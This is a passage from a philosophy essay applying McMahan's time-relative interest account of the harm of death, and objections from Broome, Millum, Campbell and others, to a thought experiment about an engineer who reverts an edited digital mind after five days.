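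McMahan thinks the difference is that both bullets belong to one chain of causes, the battle and the war behind it, while the bus and the disease are causally unrelated. He proposes imagining that the whole chain of causes leading to the death never happened, and considering what would have happened instead. Without the war, the officer would have lived to old age, but without the events that led to the accident, Joe would still have had his disease. The chain includes causes but not background conditions, such as the oxygen that Ivan breathed.

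Suppose a technician in another department, who knows nothing about the edit, has scheduled a routine restoration of the same backup for the following Saturday. This case is like Joe's, because without the engineer's reversion the edited self would have had another seven days. The engineer therefore takes about 0.019 units from her. Now suppose company policy requires the engineer to revert every edited mind after five days, and a timer will do it ten minutes later if he forgets. This case is like the cavalry officer's, because the engineer and the timer both carry out the same policy. Without the policy she would have had forty years, so the engineer can't use the timer to argue that her death was a minor matter.

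This requires us to tell where one chain of causes ends and another begins. McMahan admits that he has no analysis of the difference between a cause and a background condition and relies on intuition. That intuition may be less reliable in a data centre, where the technician's schedule and the engineer's trial might both result from the same manager's wish to save money.

The edited self can still be badly off even if the engineer took little from her. McMahan imagines Joe's mother hearing about the disease and finding no comfort in it. He thinks she is right, because Joe's great misfortune was to have no future, and the bus and the disease were jointly responsible for that. An edited self who faces two independent reversions is in the same position, because she misses out on forty years even though no one is solely responsible for that loss.

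The five-day trial is harder because it is the reason the engineer both made the edit and stopped her. If we imagine away all the causes of the reversion, we may have to imagine away the edit too, and if the edited self is a distinct individual, she then never exists. McMahan meets a similar difficulty with a woman he calls Genette, who dies young from a genetic condition without which she could not have been born. He considers three answers without choosing between them. The first is to accept that her death was no misfortune, since she had the longest life she could have had. The second is to consider how someone very like her would have fared without the condition. The third is to ask what would have happened if she had had the condition without its fatal effects.

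The edited self has a better case than Genette because the engineer could have made the same edit and left her running. The third answer therefore requires imagining only a different instruction on Saturday, whereas in Genette's case it requires imagining something causally impossible. That answer puts the edited self's loss back at forty units. Otherwise, people could make a killing harmless by planning it before they created the victim.

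McMahan allows that other comparisons are right for other purposes. A doctor deciding whether to prevent Mort's haemorrhage should ask what would happen if she prevented it, given that he already has cancer. Likewise, the engineer on Saturday morning should ask what would happen if he left the edited self running. If she would have forty years, his having always planned to stop her doesn't make stopping her less harmful. If a timer he can't disable will stop her in ten minutes, he can prevent very little of her loss, though whoever set the timer could have prevented a great deal of it.

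### How long a digital life could be

The figure of forty years assumes a human lifespan. A digital mind could last much longer, because it has no body that wears out and an operator can move it to new hardware when the old hardware fails. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) notes that if a brain emulation called Emma had an indefinitely long life, or a greater capacity to enjoy good things, because of her digital medium, death would deprive her of much more than it would a typical human. Bradley and Saad add the condition that she isn't otherwise mistreated, since losing a long bad life would be no loss.

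A life can be indefinitely long without being infinite. McMahan suggests weighting each lost good by how likely the victim was to get it. If the edited self had a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently ending, she could expect about a hundred more years, and the reversion would deprive her of about 100 units. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, she would lose about 1,000. Estimates of the harm on this account therefore depend heavily on guesses about how long companies, machines and file formats will last.

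It also depends on whether the mind would keep functioning well over time. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's hardware doesn't age but her psychology does, and her performance drops sharply if her operators run her for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. If such resets erase most of what she has become, she may have a long series of shorter lives rather than one indefinitely long life.

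A longer future increases the loss only if the edited self and the restored mind are different individuals. If Iris is one individual, the restored mind has the thousand years too, and the difference between the two lives is still zero. So longer digital lives would widen the gap between the two descriptions from forty units to a thousand.

### Deleting the edited state or storing it

Instead of deleting the edited state on Saturday, the engineer could save it to a disk before he restores the backup, so that the edited self could be run again. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, think the difference between deleting and saving matters greatly in law. They ask what rights an AI system would have if courts recognised it as a person, and they distinguish a kill switch, which destroys the system, from an off switch, which suspends it and keeps its weights and current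 state. On their view, suspension restricts the system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a human's, but doesn't violate a right to go on existing. They point out that a digital system already pauses between the ticks of its processor's clock, so being switched off is just a longer pause than usual.

Suspension is in one way easier on its subject than prison, because a prisoner experiences her sentence and loses those years of her life. If the engineer stores the edited self and somebody runs her for forty years starting in 2050, she gets all forty years. The formula then gives a loss of zero, apart from whatever she misses by waking up late. For example, her friends will have aged, and somebody else may have written a better quartet.

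But a stored state that nobody ever runs is worth no more to the edited self than a deleted one. Her life contains five days in either case, and she loses forty units. Storage helps her only if there is a chance that someone will run her again. If that chance is one in four, her expected loss is 0.75 × 40 = 30 units, compared with 40 for deletion. Alexander and Simon have in mind temporary suspension with regular safety reviews, not indefinite storage. Still, a company could store every edited self forever and respect the right to continued existence as they define it, yet each self would lose as much as if she had been deleted.

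Storage also makes it harder to say when the edited self died. If the engineer stores her on Saturday and deletes the file ten years later, she could have been started again at any time until then. So it seems more accurate to say that the reversion only stopped her and the deletion killed her. Someone who clears out the old files would then be doing something much more serious than they probably realise.

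### The newest self loses most

On the life comparative account, the harm of death is the amount of good life lost, so the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist. Many people find this hard to accept. McMahan notes in his foreword that anyone who thinks people begin to exist at conception, or at some later point before birth, seems committed to thinking that the worst deaths are those of embryos and fetuses.

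This has practical effects in public health. The Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates the harm diseases do worldwide, at first used age weights and discounting that allowed an adolescent's death to count as worse than a newborn's. Its researchers later dropped both. McMahan says that on their new assumptions, a baby who dies just after birth suffers a considerably greater misfortune than someone who dies at twenty, while a fetus that dies just before birth suffers none. Health services that followed these figures would spend much more of their money preventing deaths in early infancy and less saving older children and young adults.

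For digital minds the consequence is stranger, because an engineer can create and end new selves quickly. Suppose he makes a hundred different deep edits to Iris, runs each for one second, and restores the backup every time. If each edit creates a distinct individual who would otherwise have had forty good years, the life comparative account gives a total loss of 4,000 units, the same as if he had killed a hundred healthy adults with forty years left. None of the hundred existed long enough to finish a thought or want any of those years. McMahan's discount for weak psychological links is meant to avoid results of this kind.

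## How the time-relative interest account discounts a lost future

McMahan developed his discount in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) to explain why a baby's death seems a smaller misfortune than a young adult's, although the baby loses more good life. He thinks death is bad because of what it takes away, but that how bad it is also depends on how much the lost life mattered to the victim when she died. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan calls this her time-relative interest in avoiding death. By an interest he means a stake in something, not a feeling of concern about it, so a baby can have an interest in living with no idea of the future.

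### The prudential unity relations

The size of someone's stake in a future good depends on the prudential unity relations, which make it rational to care about a future as one's own. McMahan names three. Parfit also relied on the first two, psychological connections and psychological continuity. The third, continuity of consciousness, holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, even while unconscious.

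McMahan argues for the third relation, continuity of consciousness, with an example. Suppose a man learns that a process will erase all his memories, beliefs, desires and dispositions while his brain stays conscious, and that somebody will torture his body immediately afterwards. No psychological connections or chains would join him to the mind that feels the pain. McMahan thinks it would still be rational for him to fear the torture, and only continuity of consciousness can explain why. But this relation supports very little concern about anything else. If the blank mind were to enjoy itself thirty years later, the man would have little or no reason to look forward to that as his own pleasure.

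Another case, which McMahan calls the Cure, is meant to show how much the psychological relations matter. As McKerlie (2005) describes it in a review essay on McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*, a treatment saves a patient from a fatal disease but causes complete and permanent amnesia and radically changes his character. McMahan thinks that, before the treatment, the patient has no strong stake in how well or badly his life goes afterwards.

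McKerlie explains why McMahan needs such examples. Parfit thought that personal identity consists in psychological relations, so he could reasonably say that weaker relations justify weaker concern. McMahan thinks that identity consists in facts about the brain, so he needs another reason to give psychological relations so much weight. His argument therefore depends on readers sharing his reaction to the Cure. Asking how much pain they would put up with now to get the treatment tests this reaction better than asking whether they would take it, because a dying patient has nothing to lose by taking it.

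According to *O dano da morte* (Dossena, 2024), McMahan also judges how strongly a mind is unified over time by how much of its mental life lasts, how rich that mental life is, and how far earlier and later mental states refer to each other, as a memory refers to an experience. An animal with a few simple dispositions may keep nearly all of its mental life from one year to the next, but its mind is still weakly unified because that mental life contains little and hardly any of it refers to the past or the future.

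In Iris's case, the discount depends on the links between the edited self on Saturday and the mind she would have become if the engineer had left her running. Her links to the pre-edit mind don't affect it.

### The formula and the death of a newborn

McMahan says only that the strength of an interest is "a function of two variables", the size of the benefit and the strength of the relations. McKerlie describes the discount as proportional to the weakness of the links. The simplest formula of this kind is a sum over all the future times that the victim loses:

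interest in living on = Σ c(t) × w(t)

Here w(t) is the well-being she would have had at time t. The weight c(t) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly she is related, when she dies, to herself as she would have been at t. If a man loses three good years worth one unit each, and the weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, his interest in living them is 2.4 units. If all the weights were 1, the formula would give the same answer as the life comparative account.

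The table compares four deaths, again counting each good year as one unit. The newborn's weight comes from *Age and Death* (2015), where Millum says the choice of number is arbitrary. The other weights are arbitrary too.

| Victim | Good years lost | Average weight | Life comparative loss | Time-relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus shortly before birth | 80 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 |
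| Thirty-year-old | 50 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Eighty-year-old | 6 | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |

On the life comparative account, the fetus and the newborn are the worst off, but with the discount, the thirty-year-old is. A newborn has no plans, doesn't know that it has a future, and would later remember nothing of this part of its life. A fetus has even less to connect it to the adult it would become, perhaps only continuity of consciousness. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* concludes that dying immediately after beginning to exist is not significantly different from never existing.

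The misfortune of death therefore grows as a child develops and shrinks again as the years ahead run out. The timing of the peak is uncertain, and McMahan allows that it may come before adolescence. Millum thinks a five-year-old already has the necessary psychological capacities, since she has permanent memories and close friends and understands the difference between past and future. He argues that requiring more sophisticated projects than hers would be elitist.

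The formula simplifies McMahan's view by giving pains and pleasures the same weight. It therefore can't capture the case of the man whose mind will be wiped, who has a strong reason to fear torture and hardly any reason to look forward to pleasure, although the same relation joins him to both. The simplification matters little in Iris's case, because the years the edited self loses are good ones.

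In his book, McMahan adds other factors that make an adult's death worse than an infant's, including that it interrupts a life story already under way. McKerlie doubts that this helps, because an infant who dies has no story at all, and that should be worse than having an unfinished one. If the infant's loss still seems smaller, this must be because the infant has only a weak interest in having a complete life, which repeats the original point about psychological links. The same doubt applies to the edited self's unfinished string quartet. The quartet may give her a stronger link to the following week, but adding a further loss for the interrupted story would be double counting.

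### Bradley on the earliest deaths

Ben Bradley defends the life comparative account. Millum sets out the argument that Bradley finds in McMahan's book and then attacks:

1. If the life comparative account is true, death is extremely bad for someone who dies just after beginning to exist.
2. Never coming into existence is not bad for anyone.
3. If death is extremely bad for such an individual, and never existing is not bad for anyone, it is extremely important to prevent people from coming into existence if they would die at once.
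4. It is not extremely important to prevent this.
5. Therefore the life comparative account is false.

Bradley rejects the third premise because preventing a great harm isn't always important. Suppose a doctor cures a woman of a deadly disease, and she lives ten more years before dying of something else. Her death deprives her of a further ten years. She would have avoided that particular loss if the doctor had let her die of the disease, but she can hardly complain that he cured her, since she wouldn't have had those further ten years either way.

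Millum accepts this reply and notes that McMahan makes much the same point later in the book. But he thinks McMahan has a better argument, which starts from miscarriage. In the United States in 2008, about 1.1 million pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth, compared with about 2.5 million deaths after birth. If each fetus lost more by dying than a young adult does, finding ways to save fetuses would be one of the most urgent tasks in medicine. Even most people who believe life begins at conception don't treat it as that urgent.

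Bradley could answer that the fetus suffers a terrible harm, but that harms to beings with a lower moral status matter less. Millum objects that we usually judge how much a harm matters by how bad it is for the victim. He also thinks that people who aren't greatly troubled by miscarriage believe that the fetus loses little, rather than that it loses a great deal but doesn't count. He is probably right about what most people believe, but low spending is weak evidence for it, since governments also neglect many deaths that everyone considers terrible.

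Bradley's reply to the third premise excuses the engineer less than it seems to. If the engineer's only options were to make no edit or to make one that would last five days, making it wouldn't deprive the edited self of forty years. But he can also leave her running, just as doctors might save a fetus instead of preventing its conception.

If Bradley is right to keep the life comparative account, the verdict on Iris could change a great deal. With no discount for weak links, an edited self who is a distinct individual would lose the full forty units. The appeal to moral status would not make her loss matter less, because she can reason and make plans, unlike a fetus.

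### Broome on interests that change over time

John Broome objects that the account leads to incoherent decisions. In his example, which Millum quotes, a doctor can treat only one of two patients, a newborn and a young adult. Each has a disease that will kill her in thirty years unless the doctor treats it now. The adult has the stronger interest today in being alive in thirty years. When the deaths are due, however, the newborn will be thirty and will have more to lose than the older patient. The account therefore seems to imply that the doctor should treat the adult now and then, thirty years later, reverse that decision if she can.

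Millum replies that Broome measures the interests at the wrong time. The doctor should consider how each patient will be related to her future when she dies, so she should treat the baby, and the doctor will have no reason to change her mind later. Similarly, a person who hides a bomb in a kindergarten is no less guilty if it goes off six years later and kills children who didn't exist when he hid it. If the engineer sets a timer on Monday, a second after the edit, he can't excuse himself by saying that the edited self had little at stake at that moment, because the harm depends on her stake on Saturday.

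Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, distinguishes two interpretations of McMahan's account and raises a problem for each. On one interpretation, the strength of a person's interest in avoiding a given death can vary over her life. Broome imagines a woman of ninety who needs a painful treatment to live to ninety-five. At ninety-five she would remember her thirties but little of being ninety. The treatment might then be against her interest at ninety, although at thirty it was in her interest to have it later. At thirty, she would have had reason to stop herself from refusing it.

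McMahan replies that these facts are impossible, because any memory of her thirties that she has at ninety-five must already be in her brain at ninety. He then offers Broome a better example, a man who is an atheist at thirty, a Christian at ninety and an atheist again at ninety-five. If such conflicts are possible, McMahan accepts them, because he thinks it can be rational for people to act against their own later interests. Parfit's example is a young Russian socialist who expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give away the estates he will inherit. McMahan's reply answers the charge of incoherence but leaves open how to add up the interests someone holds at different times. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) discusses this puzzle.

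Iris, like the socialist, might make arrangements in advance, in her case by setting up the reversion before the edit. The pre-edit mind would then have an interest that conflicts with the edited self's, but the edited self would still have just as much to lose on Saturday.

On the other interpretation, only a person's relations to her future at the moment of death determine how strong her interest in avoiding that death is. Broome objects that this ranks lives in a circle. He writes a life as a list of its well-being in successive periods:

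- (1, −1, 4) is better than (1, 1, 1).
- (1, 1, 1) is better than (1), a life that ends after one period.
- (1) is better than (1, −1, 4).

The last ranking comes from the discount. Suppose that at the end of the first period, well-being in the next period has a weight of 0.9 for the person and well-being in the one after has a weight of 0.1. Her interest in living on is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, so death seems better for her, although the longer life contains four units of well-being and the shorter life contains one.

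McMahan answers that the first two rankings concern how good the lives are, while the last concerns what is in her interest at a particular time. Such different claims can't form a circle. This removes the contradiction, but only because he denies that the misfortune of death is a matter of how much worse a life goes. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, holds that asking what harm death does someone is the same as asking how good her life is.

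If harm depends on how good a life is as a whole, the strength of Iris's links to the future can't reduce it, and the answer is again forty units or none, depending on whether the edited self is a distinct individual. Readers who accepted Parfit's argument from division have a reason to side with McMahan, because they already think that a future doesn't matter merely because it is one's own. Those who rejected the argument have less reason to accept the discount. Broome himself doesn't think that an infant's death must be the worst, and he defends the common view in a different way.

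Broome also suggests counting the interests that people have in their past. He can look back now and see that dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him. McMahan replies that nobody can frustrate such an interest, because if the infant had died, there would have been no adult to look back. If the interest gave us reasons anyway, it would also give us reasons against contraception. The reply works equally well for the edited self. If the engineer spares her, she might be glad of it in thirty years, but if he doesn't, nobody will be there to have that interest.

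### Millum's puzzle about disability

Millum raises a problem using a case in which a doctor can save a newborn only by leaving her with a permanent disability that makes each year of her life half as good as a healthy one. A full life lasts eighty years. If her lost future gets a weight of 0.25, her death would be a loss of 80 × 0.25 = 20 healthy years. But illness harms a person while she lives with it, so it seems that we shouldn't discount the disability. Over her lifetime, it amounts to a loss of 80 × 0.5 = 40 healthy years. Living with the disability then looks twice as bad for her as dying, even though her life would be worth living throughout.

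Millum solves this by judging both outcomes from the newborn's position at the time of the choice. Her weak links to the future also reduce the harm of the disability, to 40 × 0.25 = 10 years. This is less than the 20 she would lose by dying, so the doctor should save her.

The engineer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose he can't repair a fault in the edited self that halves the value of each of her remaining forty years, and her weight for those years is also 0.25. If he erases her, she loses 10 units. If he adds up the fault's effects without discounting them, he gets a loss of 20 and may decide that erasing her is kinder. Discounted from her position on Saturday, the loss from the fault is only 5 units, so leaving her running is better for her.

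### Choices between patients

Millum accepts a more surprising result when the choice is between two people. A hospital has one dose of a drug, which can either save a newborn's life or prevent permanent blindness in another newborn, who will live in any case. If blindness halves the value of a year, preventing it gains 40 healthy years, while preventing the death gains only 20. Millum welcomes the conclusion that preventing the blindness does more good, but he adds that the child who would die is plausibly worse off, which is a reason to save her instead.

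*Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death* (Campbell 2019) argues that ranking young adults above newborns leads to a circular ranking. In its example, two newborns, Alex and Ben, have fatal diseases, and a clinic can receive only one of three medicines.

| | Medicine X | Medicine Y | Medicine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex dies at | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben dies at | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Y seems better than X, since it gives Alex thirty years and takes nothing from Ben. Anyone who gives priority to young adults must prefer Z to Y, because Z saves Alex from dying at thirty, while Y saves Ben only from dying as a newborn. But X seems better than Z, because X gives Ben eighty years and Z gives Alex only seventy. Someone with these preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the medicine she started with and less money. Campbell concludes that we should give up the priority for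 young adults.

McMahan accepts that the preferences are circular. When the choice is between Y and Z, Alex will live to thirty either way, and he will then have a strong interest in the next forty years. When the alternative is that he dies just after beginning to exist, he has hardly any interest in living on. So the same years can give a strong reason in one comparison and a weak one in another. If all three medicines are available, McMahan favours Y. His reply explains why the preferences are circular, but a hospital that followed them would still need a rule to stop it from repeatedly paying to swap one medicine for the next.

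The drug case and Campbell's argument do not change the verdict on a single reversion, but they would matter if a company could keep only some of its edited minds running and had to choose which.

### Holtug and Greaves on interests that never come to exist

Nils Holtug's objection concerns the morality of killing. Killing a fetus prevents it from ever having an adult's strong interests. If only interests that actually exist at some time count, the interests it would have had give no reason to spare it, however well its life would have satisfied them. Holtug finds this "actualist" view implausible. McMahan says that Hilary Greaves, in *Against "the Badness of Death"*, also attributes the view to him.

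McMahan denies that he holds the view. He thinks actualism can't guide a choice that itself determines which individuals will ever exist, and that it tends to justify whatever the person chooses. He instead distinguishes interests that will exist whatever one does from what he calls dependent interests, which exist only if one makes a particular choice. Two cases persuade him that dependent interests sometimes matter:

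- **Suffering Now:** a doctor can save a fetus by a treatment that makes it suffer moderately for a few weeks. It will then live for some years in a neutral state, followed by many years of happiness.
- **Suffering Later:** the treatment gives the fetus a few weeks of mild pleasure. Some neutral years follow, and then months of intense suffering before death.

In both cases the fetus has almost no present interest in what happens to it years later. Yet McMahan expects most people to think that the doctor should treat the fetus in Suffering Now, and he believes she shouldn't treat it in Suffering Later.

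McMahan considers a compromise he calls the Asymmetric Interest Account. Future suffering would count fully, however weakly the individual is now related to it. Future benefits would give a reason to keep the individual alive only to the extent that it now has an interest in them, although they could still compensate for suffering in the same life. The account fits common views about abortion, but McMahan recognises that it can't explain why the doctor should treat the fetus in Suffering Now.

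McKerlie sees a deeper problem. If future interests count as much as present ones, the account will usually agree with a traditional view of interests without a discount. If future suffering counts but future happiness doesn't, the difference needs an explanation, which may be the real basis of McMahan's conclusions about abortion.

In Iris's case, Holtug's objection affects what the engineer should do more than how badly he harms the edited self. If her future interests count even though she will have them only if she keeps running, he has a strong reason to spare her, however weak her links to the future are on Saturday. But the restored mind's future interests also depend on his choice, so by the same reasoning they would count in favour of the reversion, unless he has enough hardware to run both minds.

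Campbell cites Greaves's chapter on two other difficulties. One is Broome's point that a doctor who goes by her patients' present interests will act inconsistently over time. Measuring the interests at the time of death answers this. The other is that avoiding a worse death can leave a person worse off. Millum gives McMahan's example of a doctor who can save a day-old infant, who will then die at about thirty-five. The later death will be a much greater misfortune than death in infancy would have been. McMahan thinks the doctor should obviously save the infant, because its present interest, however weak, is in living and not in dying.

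The same difficulty arises if the engineer tries to minimize the misfortune of the edited self's death. If her links to her future grow stronger as she runs, he would best achieve that aim by erasing her a second after the edit, before she has formed any plans. But she is better off with five good days than with one second, even if her death on Saturday is a greater misfortune. At each moment he should compare stopping her then with letting her go on, rather than comparing one possible death with another.

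## Whether a self a few days old is strongly connected to its future

The discount for weak links seems to make the reversion almost harmless. A newborn has only just begun to exist and has only a weak interest in living on. If the edit created a new individual, the edited self was five days old on Saturday, which might suggest that she had no more at stake than a five-day-old baby.

This misunderstands why the newborn's interest is weak. McMahan attributes it to the baby's undeveloped mind, not its age. He adds that the growth of a baby's brain weakens the baby's links to the later adult, much as decay weakens them in dementia, because both change what the brain is like and what it can do. The edited self doesn't need to go through that growth. On Monday afternoon she can reason and plan as well as Iris could on Monday morning, and she expects to be around next year.

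McMahan mentions a being rather like the edited self. He says that if people came into existence with fully formed minds, as Athena emerged from the head of Zeus, it might make sense to count death just after beginning to exist as the worst death. In his reply to Campbell, he treats such an early death as no misfortune, but he assumes that the victim has no psychological connections to its later self. That assumption is plausible for a fetus but false of the edited self.

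A closer human parallel is the patient offered the Cure, a life-saving treatment that causes total amnesia and a new character. McMahan imagines her as twenty, with about sixty more years if she takes it, and thinks that before the treatment she has little stake in those years. Suppose she takes it and somebody kills her five days after she wakes up. Hardly anyone would call this a minor loss. The treatment broke her links to the woman who agreed to it, but not her links to the next sixty years. The edit likewise broke the edited self's links to the earlier self but not to its own future, and the edited self also kept the factual memories that this patient lost.

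### Three minds with forty years ahead

Suppose again that each of the forty lost years is worth one unit, and that the weight on each year falls smoothly the further ahead it lies. If the weight starts at c₀ and falls at a rate k per year, the weight after t years is c₀e^(−kt), and adding up the weighted years gives:

interest in living on = c₀ × (1 − e^(−40k)) / k

The table applies this to three minds. All the weights and rates are made up.

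| Mind | Starting weight c₀ | Rate k | Weight after ten years | Interest in living on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable edited self | 1 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Unstable edited self | 1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 2.0 |
| Newborn-like mind | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

The stable edited self changes about as slowly as a settled adult, so even the fortieth year of her future has a weight of about 0.45. Her total interest is 27.5, twenty times that of the newborn-like mind. A higher starting weight for the newborn, such as the 0.25 that Millum uses, would raise its interest to 6.9, still only a quarter of hers. The formula doesn't include how long a mind has already existed, so an edited self who had run for ten years would also get 27.5 if she had the same future ahead of her.

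The unstable edited self has hardly more at stake than the newborn-like mind, but in her case the reason is that her character will change quickly. Her new values may clash with her old memories and keep shifting, or the company may plan to edit her again every few months. Her weights halve about every seventeen months. Being new is not the cause, since a man of fifty whose character was about to change as quickly would be in the same position.

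The figure of 2 is probably too low, because it counts only direct links. McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, also counts overlapping chains. He calls a mind strongly connected across two times if it has at least half as many direct links as a normal person has from one day to the next, and strongly continuous if a chain of strong connections of any length joins the two times. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the unstable self loses only about 0.14 per cent of her links overnight, so if she changes gradually, she is strongly continuous with the mind she would be in forty years. Only edits that each removed more than half of her links at once would weaken the chain much. McMahan doesn't say how much continuity counts compared with direct connections, so it isn't clear how far the figure should rise.

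How strongly she is connected to her future also depends on how she changes. McMahan considers the objection that his view makes personal growth undesirable because growth breaks links. He replies that working to become a better person also creates links, such as the one between wanting to change and succeeding. So an edited self who is slowly becoming a composer because she wants to be one may lose fewer links than her rate of change suggests. If an engineer keeps altering her instead, she gains no links of this kind to offset those she loses.

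Even abrupt edits would leave her some interest in her future if they spared her mental abilities. In the book, McMahan thinks that a person about to lose all her memories and character, but not her abilities, would still suffer a serious misfortune by dying before the loss. He is more pessimistic about a similar case in his later essay on interests. If keeping her abilities meant that the unstable self's weights never fell below 0.2, her interest would be about 9 units instead of 2.

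An engineer might try to exploit the discount by scrambling a stable edited self on Friday, so that she has less to lose when she is erased on Saturday. McMahan discusses a similar plan, in which a man erases his dying friend's memories and character to make the death less tragic. He answers that the erasure is itself a misfortune and that the friend loses just as much overall, with the loss divided between the erasure and the death. This answer doesn't cover an engineer who builds the instability into the original edit on Monday, because the edited self then never has a stronger interest to lose. That engineer would be making a self with less at stake, because she would be only weakly connected to her future.

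The age of the edited self does matter as evidence. Twenty years of steady values are a good reason to expect Iris's values to last, but five days provide little evidence about whether the new ones will. If the engineer thinks the stable and unstable cases are equally likely, her expected interest is about 14.8 units. This is a large discount, but it comes from his ignorance and would shrink as he learned more about how long such edits last.

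### What a five-day-old self lacks

The edited self has had only five days to form links of her own. She has her memories of those days, perhaps one new friend and a few pages of a string quartet. This hardly matters after the light edit, because she still has Iris's old friendships and plans and cares about them.

The self's short history matters more after the deep edit. McMahan thinks that links between states that refer to each other, such as a plan and its fulfilment, unify a life more deeply than a trait that merely persists. The deeply edited Iris remembers planning a trip with her oldest friend but may no longer want to go, and the plans she does care about are at most five days old. That might justify starting her weights at, say, 0.9 instead of 1, which would reduce her interest from 27.5 to 24.8. Only a far greater reduction would bring her interest close to the newborn's.

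McMahan thinks an account based on lost interests misses part of what is bad about death, because death can also affect the meaning and value of the life before it, for instance by wasting what the victim has invested. He gives the example of a poor student who works her way through medical school, with no time for sleep or pleasure, and dies in an accident soon after finishing her training. Those years would have been worthwhile if she had become a surgeon, but her death made them pointless. The edited self's death can waste at most five days of her effort. The engineer may have spent months designing the edit, but his effort doesn't make her death worse *for her*. McMahan makes the same point against Ronald Dworkin, who counts what nature and other people have invested in a fetus, by arguing that even if those investments make the fetus more valuable, they don't give it more to lose.

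David Velleman denies that later events can change how well someone was doing at an earlier time. On his view, the student's early death lowers what those years contributed to her life as a whole but does not change her well-being during them. McMahan thinks this is arbitrary, because Velleman allows later events to change the value of longer periods, and a moment is only a short period. Very little of the edited self's loss depends on who is right.

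Her story has also barely begun. McMahan compares an infant's death to a story that consists only of the words "Once upon a time", which can't end badly because it isn't yet a story. After the light edit, though, she is in the middle of a story that started twenty years ago and means to continue it. McMahan also warns against giving this factor too much weight. An old woman may need one more year to round off her life, and a ten-year-old's life may have no clear direction yet, but it would be absurd to think the old woman's death far worse than the child's. McKerlie worries that the interrupted story merely repeats the point about psychological links, which is another reason to give this factor little weight.

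Desert might also make erasing her less harmful. Feldman argues that a newly conceived fetus loses little by dying because it has done almost nothing to deserve the goods of its future. By this reasoning, someone who has made only five days of effort deserves hardly any of her next forty years. McMahan replies that almost nobody deserved, as a baby, the good things that later happened to them, and that this doesn't make a good life any less good. Whether she would deserve those goods when they came could matter, but there is no reason to expect the edited self to be less deserving than anyone else.

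On one of McMahan's factors, the edited self's short life makes her death worse, because he thinks death is a greater misfortune for someone who has so far gained little from life. If she is a distinct individual, she has gained about 0.014 units, and the twenty good years she remembers belonged to somebody else, though the memories may comfort her. A newborn has gained just as little, but McMahan says a baby is "too shallow a vessel" to hold so great a loss, since losing future goods can be a grave misfortune only for someone with a developed mind, which the edited self has.

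### Desires the engineer installed

Some philosophers explain the badness of death by the desires it leaves unsatisfied. As McMahan reports, Bernard Williams argued that wanting something gives a person a reason to resist whatever would stop them from getting it, and death would stop people from getting most of what they want. Only categorical desires count, since only they give someone a reason to stay alive. The desire to scratch an itch doesn't count, because the itch going away would be just as good.

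On this view a newborn has almost nothing to lose, but the edited self may have a great deal, because after the light edit she still wants nearly everything Iris wanted. Her new love of music may add less than one would expect, since wanting to hear a song if she happens to be running gives her no reason to keep running, whereas wanting to finish the quartet does.

A desire that the engineer installed on Monday may matter as much as one Iris has had for twenty years. McMahan thinks that losing a future good is worse for someone who already wanted it, and that "perhaps" it also matters how long she had wanted it. But one of his own examples suggests that the length of time doesn't matter. Some people agree to have a child only to please a partner, and then find that the birth changes what they care about most. When his daughter is five days old, such a father's wish to see her grow up may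 be just as recent. If he died that week, we wouldn't think he had lost less because the wish was so new.

Unlike the father's wish, which came from meeting his daughter, the edited self's wish came from an engineer. McMahan makes an exception for desires that a person would prefer not to have, since losing such a desire may be better for her than satisfying it. If the edited self resents her new obsession with music, frustrating it may not harm her. If she is glad of it, its origin seems to matter less, because nobody chooses most of what they care about. But the engineer could have installed the gladness too, so her approval is weaker evidence than the father's would be.

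How long the desire would have lasted matters more. McMahan thinks the loss of a good is worst when the victim wants it at death and would still have wanted it when it came. The loss is somewhat less bad if she would have come to want the good only later, and less bad still if she would have stopped wanting it by the time it came. So if the edited self's wish to write quartets would have faded by spring, leaving it unsatisfied adds little to her loss. If the wish would have lasted the rest of her life, leaving it unsatisfied adds much more, even though the wish is only five days old.

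Desires can't fully explain why death is bad. If they did, death might be bad for a baby only if it was awake, because a sleeping baby presumably has no such desires. A teenager who dies also loses the pleasures of middle age, although few teenagers want them. McMahan therefore holds that desire adds weight to goods that count anyway. He also gives a little weight to the wish to go on living, which can make death worse even for a frail old man with nothing else to live for. If the edited self learns of the reversion on Thursday and wants to live, that wish adds slightly to what she loses.

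Other philosophers deny that losing future goods is enough to make a death bad. Fuller (2022), in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, attributes to Christopher Belshaw and David Velleman the view that the victim must also be a person, with a capacity for reason and a sense of herself as existing over time. Fuller rejects this view because of what it implies about animals. The edited self would meet even this stricter requirement, though a newborn would not.

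### Counting interests moment by moment

McMahan's reply to Broome left open how to add up the interests someone has at different times. We sometimes need to consider interests from more than one time. An injury before birth sets back only a weak interest of the fetus, but McMahan points out that it may frustrate many strong interests the person will have throughout her life. This might suggest adding up every interest an event frustrates, at every moment someone has it.

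Adding up a person's interest over every past moment gives absurd results for deaths. Suppose a woman of thirty and a woman of sixty die in the same accident, and each would have had twenty more good years. The older woman's death would count as about twice as bad, because she has had an interest in those years at about twice as many moments. The edited self has had only five days to build up an interest in the forty years it loses. The pre-edit mind would have had twenty years, so the edited self's loss would count for roughly 1/1,500 as much as the same loss to the pre-edit mind.

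The number of past moments can't matter in this way. If the sixty-year-old had come into existence only a year ago, with all her apparent memories, her death would be no less bad, because she would still lose the same twenty years and be just as closely linked to them.

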